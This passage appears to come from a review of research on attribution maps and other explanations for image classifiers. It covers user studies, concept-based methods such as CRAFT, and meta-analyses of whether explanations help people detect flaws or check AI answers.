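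In a survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, roughly two thirds favoured deployment. The nonsensical explanations therefore often failed to change a decision. The survey does not show that the charts persuaded participants to favour deployment, since many relied on their general experience and the model was about 90% accurate.

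Simple remedies may not be enough. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretability Gone Bad* that interactive elements, which designers often add to make people think more carefully, did not help. Experience may change how people use these tools, though not always for the better. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied 23 data scientists and found that curiosity motivated the novices, while experts cared more about efficiency and caution. In the bird study, the most experienced participants mostly kept to the maps they knew, while less experienced ones tried more kinds of explanation.

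### Claims about game-playing agents

Scientists can also read too much into maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed research on agents, which are neural networks that choose moves in Atari video games based on the screen and learn from the points they earn. Of 90 papers, 11 used attribution maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

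The maps could not refute many of these claims, because the scientists had started with a highlight and a move, then thought of something the agent might have learned that would produce both. A different highlight would have led them to a different explanation. In a game about crossing a road, one paper concluded that the agent "correctly ignores" distant cars because they had no highlight. If the cars had been highlighted, the paper could just as easily have concluded that the agent was watching them. Another paper claimed that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong.

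"Exploratory Not Explanatory" proposes that every claim based on a saliency map should state which object is highlighted, what the agent has learned about it, and what behaviour results. Researchers can then change the game and see whether the claim holds. The paper does this with Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers move objects and alter other parts of the game. Many attribution methods blur or cover pixels, which can produce screens that would never occur in play. When researchers move an object in Toybox, the game itself draws the new screen.

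Their first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to make a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it, and maps do highlight the tunnel. If the highlight meant that the agent recognised tunnels, it should have stayed about the same when the researchers shifted the wall sideways. Instead, it weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

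The highlight therefore depended on where the tunnel was. The researchers measured only the highlights, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at tunnels in their usual place. But the map was not evidence that the agent had learned a general idea of a tunnel.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, possibly because the agent had memorised a route and used the score to keep its place. The researchers held the score at one value, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few moves, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's results got worse by different amounts, but the highlight on the score hardly changed.

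The maps correctly showed that the score mattered. But they looked much the same whether a change did a little damage or a lot, so they couldn't show how the agent used the score.

For the third test, Atrey and colleagues used a pattern they thought they had seen while watching several games of Amidar. The maps seemed to highlight enemies more strongly when the enemies were close to the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for danger. Measurements from 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference. With a second attribution method, nearby enemies were slightly brighter in the recorded frames, but this effect largely disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies.

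A game provides thousands of maps to combine, far more than the 149 or 313 in the earlier calculation, but experts who watched them still saw a pattern that measurement did not support. Seeing more maps gives people more chances to imagine a flaw as well as to notice a real one.

The researchers tested two games and one type of agent and did not retest most of the 46 claims, so some may well be true. They recommend using maps to explore ideas and then checking those ideas with other experiments. For example, one of the three claims with experimental support came from maps of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, which suggested that it had memorised positions in the maze. To test this, the scientists who made the claim placed an extra pellet beside the agent's usual route, and the agent went past without eating it.

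## Experiments that add what the maps lack

Atrey and colleagues left the maps as they were and proposed checking every claim with a further experiment. Other researchers have tried to improve the explanations by showing which property a network responded to, selecting or grouping the maps, or presenting the evidence against an answer beside the evidence for it. Each addition also tests one of the proposed reasons why the maps fail, because if users fail for lack of something, they should do better once they have it.

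The results of these tests are usually hard to interpret because a new method tends to give people more to look at, in a different format, and its inventors usually run the test. The results are most informative when the comparison group sees almost the same display without the new element.

### How CRAFT finds concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) presents a method meant to show which concepts a network uses as well as which parts of an image influence its output. The method handles one class at a time and, unlike TCAV, doesn't need anyone to suggest the concepts.

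1. Collect the pictures that the network assigns to the class, including its mistakes, and cut them into random crops.
2. Run the crops through the network as far as a late layer and record the activations, so that each crop becomes a list of numbers, none of them negative.
3. Find a small set of patterns that add up, in different amounts, to every crop's list. Each pattern is a concept.
4. Score each concept by how much the network's output depends on it.
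5. Map each concept back onto individual pictures.

Step 3 is a non-negative matrix factorisation. If the rows of a matrix $A$ hold the crops' activations, the software looks for

$$A \approx U W^{T}, \qquad U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0,$$

where each column of $W$ is a concept and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. Suppose the layer produced only three numbers, with the pattern (2, 0, 1) for snow and (0, 3, 1) for fur. A crop with the activations (4, 3, 3) would then contain two units of snow and one of fur. Because no amount can be negative, concepts can only add to each other and never cancel, which tends to produce parts that people recognise.

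To score the concepts, the software multiplies each amount by a random factor between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. A concept's score is its total Sobol index, the share of the variance in the output that would remain, on average, if the factors for all the other concepts stayed fixed. If the output were three times the snow factor plus the fur factor, snow would score 0.9 and fur 0.1, because tripling a quantity multiplies its variance by nine.

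Last, the software applies an ordinary attribution method, such as Grad-CAM, to the amount of each concept instead of the class score, which gives each concept its own heatmap. If a concept seems to mix several things, the software can repeat the factorisation on an earlier layer, using the 10% of crops that contain the most of that concept.

In one example, a network labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon "shovel", and a plain heatmap did not show why. CRAFT identified the two most influential concepts as dirt and ski pants, which people often wear in photographs of shovelling snow. But the researchers supplied those names. The software only displays the crops that contain the most of a concept, and viewers have to work out what the crops have in common. In a separate test, people had to pick out which of five crops belonged to a different concept. Machine-learning experts succeeded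 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing, so the concepts were fairly coherent but far from obvious.

### Concepts on the wolves, leaves and foxes

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the three prediction tasks from Colin and colleagues' study. The two teams shared some researchers. The table gives participants' average accuracy over the three sessions, with the Utility score in brackets.

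| Shown during training | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Plain gradient maps | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Grad-CAM maps | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| ACE, an earlier concept method | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT concepts without maps | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
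| CRAFT concepts with maps | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

On the foxes, people who saw CRAFT's concepts predicted the network's answers about eight points less accurately than people who saw no explanation. All three groups shown concepts scored below the group without explanations in every session.

This result doesn't fit well with the theory that maps fail because they don't show what the network responds to. The theory was meant to explain the fox case, so concepts should have helped most there. Instead, they helped most with the wolves, where location alone had already helped people a lot.

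The wolf results suggest that the two kinds of information complement each other. Grad-CAM maps raised accuracy by 21 points, concepts alone by 23 and both together by 33. However, a crop of snow shows which part of the image the network used as well as what it detected there, so the concepts-only group also had location information. People who saw both concepts and maps also had more to study than anyone else. The figures for the older methods are identical to those Colin and colleagues had published, so Fel and colleagues apparently recruited new people only for the concept methods and compared them with participants from the earlier study. Differences between the two sets of participants may account for part of the gain.

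The failure on the foxes doesn't refute the theory, because CRAFT may not have supplied the right information. It looks for concepts within one class at a time and scores them by their effect on the output for that class. A pointed ear could matter a great deal for "kit fox" and just as much for "red fox", and then it wouldn't help anyone predict which answer the network will give. CRAFT's scores help explain why the network answers "husky", but not why it answers "husky" rather than "shih-tzu".

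The network may also use features that people have no concept for. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) considers two explanations for the disappointing user studies: that maps reveal too little, and that the models don't reason in a way people can follow. CRAFT addresses the first. To address the second, Fel trained networks to imitate human explanations as well as to give correct answers, and their accuracy also improved. If the second explanation is right for the foxes, a better display of the same network might not help.

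### Separating one map into several

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* describes a method that starts from a single prediction. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the network's output back to the pixels. The new method lets those shares through only one channel of a chosen layer, meaning the responses of a single filter. A unit $j$ in that layer passes the following share to a unit $i$ below it:

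$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_j\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has received, $z_{ij}/z_j$ is the fraction of its input that came from unit $i$, and $\delta_j$ is 1 if the unit belongs to the chosen channel and 0 if not. The maps for all the channels add up to the ordinary map. For example, a pixel on a bird's head with a relevance of 5 might have received 4 through a channel for red spots and 1 through a channel for black eyes.

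To show what a channel responds to, the software finds the pictures in which that channel contributed most to a prediction and masks everything but the relevant part. In one example, the ordinary map of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, highlighted the head, but the separate maps showed that the most relevant feature was the dotted pattern on its body. Presumably the dots' relevance was spread thinly over a large area, so no single part of it stood out.

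The researchers tested the method on a planted flaw. They trained one network to rely on a thick black border around the picture and another that didn't use the border. Online workers, who needed no knowledge of AI, saw explanations of pictures with the border and judged whether it had affected the prediction. Each of five methods had 25 participants.

| | Correctly blamed the border | Wrongly blamed the border |
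|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 27.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 47.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 50.3% |

If half of the networks an engineer inspects rely on the border, someone using the new method who answers "yes" is right 76% of the time, compared with 61% for Grad-CAM and 52% for integrated gradients. People using integrated gradients were still the most confident, at about 77%. Those using the new method gave the lowest ratings for clarity, perhaps because they had much more to read.

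This study tests whether people understand the model, since they had to decide what the network relied on. The comparison with ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation is especially useful because both methods pass relevance back in the same way, yet the new one led to significantly better judgements. But the new display added example pictures as well as separate maps, and no group saw the examples alone.

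The flaw was also tied to a specific location, so a correct plain map could have exposed it. The high rate of false alarms with Grad-CAM is therefore at least as much evidence of incorrect or ambiguous maps as of missing information about what the network detected. Everyone knew to look for a border, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected the results. They recommend testing the method on flaws that users don't know about.

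### Recognising a concept without understanding the model

Other user studies of concepts test something easier. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with words instead of activations. A language model lists visual attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and segmentation software finds them in pictures. The method then computes a direction in the network's activations for each attribute, as TCAV does, and uses it to map where the attribute appears and how much it contributed to the answer.

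In one study, 58 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate concepts of the same class, each shown as a set of typical examples. People were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with a third concept method. They could select up to three candidates, so guessing may have been right more than 20% of the time.

The study tested recognition. A person can match a yellow beak with other yellow beaks without knowing whether the network would still output "hornbill" if the beak were black. Participants didn't predict the network's outputs or look for a flaw, and no group used plain maps, so the study doesn't show whether concepts give people more insight into a model than maps do.

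Concepts that begin as a language model's description of a class are also likely to be recognisable whether or not the network uses them. ConEx goes further and discards concepts that cover too little of the object, so it would probably remove snow, which lies outside the wolf. Elisha and colleagues suggest that human-like concepts may help explanations reflect meaningful features instead of background artefacts. For someone checking a model, leaving out those artefacts would be a serious defect, because the network may rely on them.

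Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, came closer to testing prediction. They studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which should be active at once. Ideally, each number, called a feature, stands for one concept. In the user study, the list had 12,288 features, about 100 of them active at a time.

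Participants studied two features. For each, they saw five pictures divided into 16 squares, with each square scored low, medium or high for how strongly the feature responded there. They described what the feature detected, then predicted the scores for ten new pictures. Most recognised that one feature detected branches and the other water. The average correlation between predicted and real scores was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 is perfect.

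So participants learned something about one component of a network that carried over to new pictures, but they didn't learn how a network makes decisions. The researchers attached no classifier, so participants had no classifications to predict. Someone who knows that a feature detects water still doesn't know whether a bird classifier would mistake a duck on grass for another species. The averages also overstate how well participants did, because Chiaburu and colleagues excluded 5 of the 21 for giving missing or very vague descriptions of both features.

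### Choosing and grouping examples

If people fail because they can't combine many maps, they may do better with a few well-chosen ones. LIME's selection procedure puts the weights from the explanations in a table with one row for each explained example and one column for each feature, such as a word. A feature's overall importance is the square root of the sum of the absolute weights in its column. The procedure then picks examples one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the greatest total importance from features not yet covered.

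Suppose the word "refund" has an importance of 3, "Chicago" 2 and "pool" 1. The software first picks a review explained by "refund" and "Chicago", which covers a total importance of 5. A review explained by "refund" and "pool" would now add only 1, because "refund" is already covered, so the software would pick a review that adds a more important new word over it.

The square root raises the relative importance of rare features. If every weight is 1, a feature that appears in 200 explanations has an importance of about 14.1, and one that appears in 20 has an importance of about 4.5, or roughly a third as much. Someone who reads 20 selected explanations will therefore see even a rare flaw, unless the selection keeps favoring other features not yet covered, including harmless oddities.

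Ribeiro and colleagues compared selected examples with random ones. Both groups saw LIME explanations and only the choice of examples differed, so the experiment isolates its proposed reason better than most. It is good evidence that selection matters, but only for text, where a word is the same feature in every review. A patch of one photograph has no counterpart in the next, so the software would first need a way to tell that two patches show the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing the patches' colours. Combining maps therefore partly depends on knowing what they highlight, so the first and fourth proposed reasons aren't independent.

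Spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this problem by comparing only the maps. The software makes a map for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size, and links each map to the ones most similar to it. It then divides the maps into groups, with many links within groups and few between them. A person looks through the groups for anything odd.

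Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a horse classifier built with an older technique than neural networks. Some groups of maps highlighted the horse and rider or the hurdles at a jumping event. Others highlighted a source tag, a line of text a photographer had put at the bottom of many horse pictures. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) later trained a neural network on the same collection of photographs and found that it relied on the tag too. In one horse picture, the tag stood out even in a map designed to keep only the most certain highlights.

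With grouping, a developer doesn't have to remember the 3rd, 41st and 97th maps to notice that they have something in common, because the software puts them side by side. But the developer still has to work out what they have in common and whether it is a problem. In the horse study, the tag maps fell into two groups, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, and a person had to see that both showed the same shortcut. The method sorts maps by position, so if a tag could appear anywhere, two maps that highlight it in different places might be no more alike than any other pair. The method's inventors also interpreted the groups, so their demonstration doesn't show how often other developers would spot the tag.

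Concept relevance propagation groups pictures by what the network used in them instead of where it was. The researchers began with a picture of a safe whose map highlighted a band across the middle, where there was a watermark. They found the filters that responded to the watermark and searched for other pictures in which one of those filters had mattered. They found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same filter also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it might have harmed good predictions. The network still recognised the safe after they switched off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark. These experiments come much closer to describing the whole model than any single heatmap does, but the method's inventors again did the interpreting.

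### Evidence for and against an answer

None of these methods directly discourages people from treating a sensible explanation as confirmation. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes an alternative called "evaluative AI", which doesn't necessarily recommend an answer. The user chooses a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis, and the system gives evidence for and against it. Someone who suspects that a bird is a lorikeet would also see evidence that it isn't one.

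Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this idea on house prices. Their system measures the weight of evidence that a feature provides for a hypothesis:

$$\text{weight} = \log \frac{P(\text{feature, if the hypothesis is true})}{P(\text{feature, if the hypothesis is false})}$$

If 60% of expensive houses but only 20% of the others are well built, being well built adds $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ to the evidence for "expensive". If 10% of expensive houses and 40% of the others are very old, being very old subtracts about 1.4. The user sees both figures, whereas a heatmap that ignores signs would only mark construction and age as important.

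The 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw its answer with the evidence for and against it, another saw the same evidence with the answer hidden, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges without an answer.

| | Answer and its evidence | Same evidence, answer hidden | Evidence for all three ranges |
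|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Difference | 8.3 points | 4.5 points | 22.3 points |

Le and colleagues emphasise that evidence for every range reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 20 points. But hiding the answer did that too, without any evidence about the alternatives. The third group, however, still agreed with most of the right answers. Its members told right answers from wrong ones far better than either of the other groups, and took no longer. They also did slightly better on a score that rewards people for being confident only when they are correct.

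This is the best result here for an interface designed to counter hasty acceptance, but the interface may have worked for another reason. The third group saw three sets of evidence instead of one, so participants could tell that the AI was unsure when two price ranges had similar support. They might have learned the same thing from a confidence score, but no group had one. No group saw the AI's answer without an explanation either, so the study can't show that plausible explanations led people to accept wrong answers. When the evidence clearly favored the wrong price range, people followed it. For one house, every participant who saw all the evidence chose "medium" when the correct answer was "high".

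Participants in this trial also didn't have to commit to a hypothesis first. Le and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. But radiologists who worked this way were less inclined to use the AI's advice even when it was more accurate than they were. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that evaluative systems take more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

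Photographs lack the named features that house price data has, so *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) combines the weight of evidence with automatically extracted concepts to show users the positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) would also let users dispute the weight of a piece of evidence or add their own.

These interfaces are less helpful to people who don't know which flaw to look for, because the hypotheses they present are possible answers, such as grades of arthritis, rather than possible faults in the model, such as reliance on a hospital tag. Le and colleagues mention dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion. A model might treat the hair as strong evidence, but a clinician should ignore it, which is possible only if the display identifies the evidence as hair. If a highlight covers both the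 lesion and the hair over it, the clinician can't tell which one the model used.

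## What reviews of the user studies find

User studies of attribution maps differ so much in their tasks, networks and comparison groups that a reader can find one to support almost any conclusion. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review by the engineering psychologist Romy Müller, looks for a pattern across 68 studies from 52 publications. Müller released it in 2024 and published a journal version in 2025.

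Müller included only studies that used real attribution maps of real neural networks, worked with images, and measured what people could do. These criteria exclude studies that measured only trust or satisfaction. They also exclude experiments with simulated maps, like Baer and colleagues', in which the researchers know what the correct map is.

### What the percentages mean

Müller described each study with 70 variables, including whether the maps helped, hurt or made no difference. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with a baseline, 55.3% found some benefit, 29.8% some harm and 70.2% some null effect. These figures add up to more than 100% because a study counts under every result it reports. In one study, physicians looked for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Maps improved their accuracy when the disease was present, reduced it when the disease was absent, and made no difference overall,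 so the study counts under all three results.

A count like this ignores the size of the effects, and small studies distort it. Suppose maps really helped in all 47 studies, but each study had only a 40% chance of detecting the benefit. About 19 studies would report a benefit and 28 would report none. The opposite error can happen too. If a study tests six useless methods, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking helpful by luck, the chance of at least one apparent benefit is

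$$1 - 0.975^6 \approx 14\%.$$

Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, so many of the recorded benefits and drawbacks could be due to chance. Müller deliberately set no quality standard and warns against overinterpreting the percentages.

The baselines also vary. Only 38 of the 68 studies had a condition without explanations, so some of the 47 must have used a weaker baseline, such as random guessing. *HIVE*, for example, had no group without explanations, but Müller counts all four of its studies in the review as showing a benefit. Some results also appear twice. Müller lists the fox task once from Colin and colleagues and once from Fel and colleagues, although both papers give the same accuracy figures for ordinary maps, and counts the first entry as a null effect and the second as a negative effect.

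Plain maps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with extended maps or another kind of explanation. But about half of the 52 publications presented a new technical method with a user study to evaluate it, and Müller points out that researchers often design such studies to show their own method at its best. Müller also writes that maps combined with concepts beat plain maps in every study, but the review's own table shows that CRAFT did not beat them on the foxes.

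### Tasks that depend on location

The review's main finding is that maps help when people can do the task by knowing which parts of an image the model uses. Müller sorted the studies by what each task required of people, because tasks with similar instructions can require different things. In all three of Colin and colleagues' tasks, for example, people predicted a model's answers, but the wolf task required them to notice a bias, and the fox task required them to understand why the model confused two similar animals.

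| What people had to do | Studies with a baseline | Some benefit | Some cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a bug or bias | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Learn which features lead to correct answers | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Understand why the model makes mistakes | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The middle row includes studies that used maps to teach people. In one, people learned to tell apart kinds of butterfly, eye disease or Chinese character, and maps shown as feedback during training improved their accuracy in a later test. A highlight can show a beginner which part of a butterfly to look at.

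In other studies, showing people where to look was of little use. When people estimated age from faces, neither the presence nor the quality of a map affected their accuracy. Müller suggests that they already knew where to look but had trouble estimating age from wrinkles. In a study of experienced chess players, one kind of map improved their choice of moves, while two others made it worse by highlighting too few or too many positions on the board.

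Maps also gave little help to people who were classifying images themselves. They usually didn't make doctors more accurate at reading medical images, and specialists looking for mines in sonar images took longer with maps and were no more accurate.

These results are the best evidence against the claim that maps always fail. A developer who suspects that a network relies on the background has good reason to look at maps, even though they may not help someone decide whether a bird is a lorikeet.

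However, the evidence on detecting bias is weaker than the count of eight studies out of nine suggests. Neither Balayn and colleagues' study nor Ribeiro and colleagues' study had a comparison group without maps. One of the eight entries is Sun and colleagues' interviews with five developers, and the wolf task appears twice. That leaves at most four independent experiments. In one of them, Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers, the benefit was modest.

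The bottom row of the table is based on even less evidence: the fox task, counted twice, and Shen and Huang's two experiments. Their results also don't fit the pattern well, because maps didn't help even with the background errors.

Müller's reasoning also risks being circular. Müller had to rely on published descriptions to infer what each task demanded, and acknowledges that this leaves room for error. Müller also drew the list of relevant factors from the studies' results instead of fixing it in advance. Someone who already knows that maps failed on the foxes may be more inclined to decide that the fox task required more than location. As a better test, Müller recommends comparing tasks that look alike but make different demands on people.

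### What the review implies for the proposed reasons

Maps generally helped users when the location alone was enough to answer the question. This supports the idea that maps fail because they don't show what the model used at the highlighted place.

Müller also found some evidence that people take a sensible map as confirmation. In one study, well-placed highlights made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. In the study of diabetic eye disease, maps led physicians to see disease in healthy eyes.

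The review doesn't test the other two reasons. It doesn't separate people who knew which flaw to look for from people who didn't, so it can't show whether a hint would have made the maps more useful. It also excludes studies of purely global explanations and doesn't examine whether people can combine many maps to understand the whole model.

The review found that even badly distorted maps usually did people no harm, but this may not count against the rival explanation, that the maps are wrong. In several of these studies, a "low-quality" map was one that highlighted areas people considered irrelevant. Researchers often produced such maps by training a network on a spurious signal, and those maps may have been correct even though they looked implausible.

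Müller gives another possible reason why map quality made so little difference, which is that a misplaced highlight can't do much harm in a task that doesn't depend on location. Müller and colleagues ran a separate experiment on finding faults in visual quality control, where location is essential. People performed worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanation. Correct maps may therefore matter most in the tasks where maps can help.

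### Explanations that let people check an answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, you have to solve the maze yourself to be sure. If it also draws the path, you can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Many hard problems in computer science are similar, in that a solution can take an enormous amount of time to find but is quick to check.

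Being able to check answers can make even a poor AI useful. Suppose the AI is right with probability $a$, a person working alone is right with probability $h$, and the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is correct. The person accepts the right answers and solves the other problems unaided, so

$$\text{accuracy together} = a + (1-a)h.$$

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. This is complementary performance, meaning the person and the AI do better together than either alone.

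Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the team of person and AI did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so without explanations. Only two of the 29 results involve attribution maps, Nguyen and colleagues' study and *HIVE*, and in both the team failed to beat the better of the person and the AI.

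An attribution map of a photograph rarely lets a viewer verify the network's answer, because the map can highlight a sensible region even when the answer is wrong. A highlight on the background may show that the network relied on the wrong evidence, but the answer can still be right. To find out, the viewer has to identify the subject of the photograph, such as a bird, from scratch.

On this account, more faithful maps wouldn't help much with individual decisions. Fok and Weld argue that even an explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning is good enough if it lets people check the answer. This contradicts the rival account, but only for individual decisions. They don't apply their argument to debugging, where they think faithful explanations may well be useful.

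Their evidence has a weakness similar to Müller's. They decided which explanations allowed verification, and the five successes involved different tasks from most of the failures. Four of the successes involved answering questions and the fifth involved a maze, while many of the failures involved predictions about reoffending, income or loans, which nobody can check when they are made. The comparison therefore can't show whether the explanations or the tasks led to the successes.

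The maze example suggests why maps might help with some pictures. If a highlight leads a doctor to a small lesion, the doctor can look and see that it is there. But this kind of check may only confirm disease. A highlight can't prove that an eye is healthy, just as an invalid path doesn't prove that a maze has no way through. This fits the physicians' results, in which maps helped them with diseased eyes and misled them with healthy ones.

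Fok and Weld also predicted that if an AI has to say which of three exits is closest, showing the path to its chosen exit won't help, but showing the shortest path to each exit will. In a later experiment with house prices by Le and colleagues, people were similarly best at judging the AI's answers when they saw the evidence for all three price ranges.

### More recent reviews

A meta-analysis averages the sizes of effects, which avoids the main problem with counting outcomes. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification decisions. People who received an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people who received the answer alone, by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 10 percentage points, this would be a gain of 0.9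 points. People who received both the answer and an explanation did better than people who had no AI by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit apparently came from the AI's answers.

Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated how likely each study was to be biased by problems such as poor randomisation or selective reporting.

| Risk of bias | Average gain from adding explanations |
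|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Explanations that score the importance of features, which include attribution maps, gave a gain of 0.11, not significantly different from the gains from other types of explanation. This figure also covers highlighted words and columns of data, so it isn't an estimate for images alone. Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the model's answers or saw explanations only after a task. Müller found benefits for these uses, among others, so the two reviews don't contradict each other.

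Haag also suggests that results may vary because some explanations suit the task better than others, but didn't test this. At least one of the included studies complicates Müller's pessimistic view of maps for classifying pictures. Visitors to an art festival judged whether mushrooms were edible, and those who saw highlighted pixels did better than those who had the AI's support without explanations.

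Other reviews show that much of the research can't answer such questions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 publications that measured trust and 23 that measured performance, but only two that measured reliance, meaning whether people would hand control to the machine.

Participants also seldom find out whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct outcome. Only three of the ten tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial, and none compared people who received this feedback with people who didn't. Some failures blamed on explanations may therefore have occurred because people weren't given a chance to learn when to rely on them.
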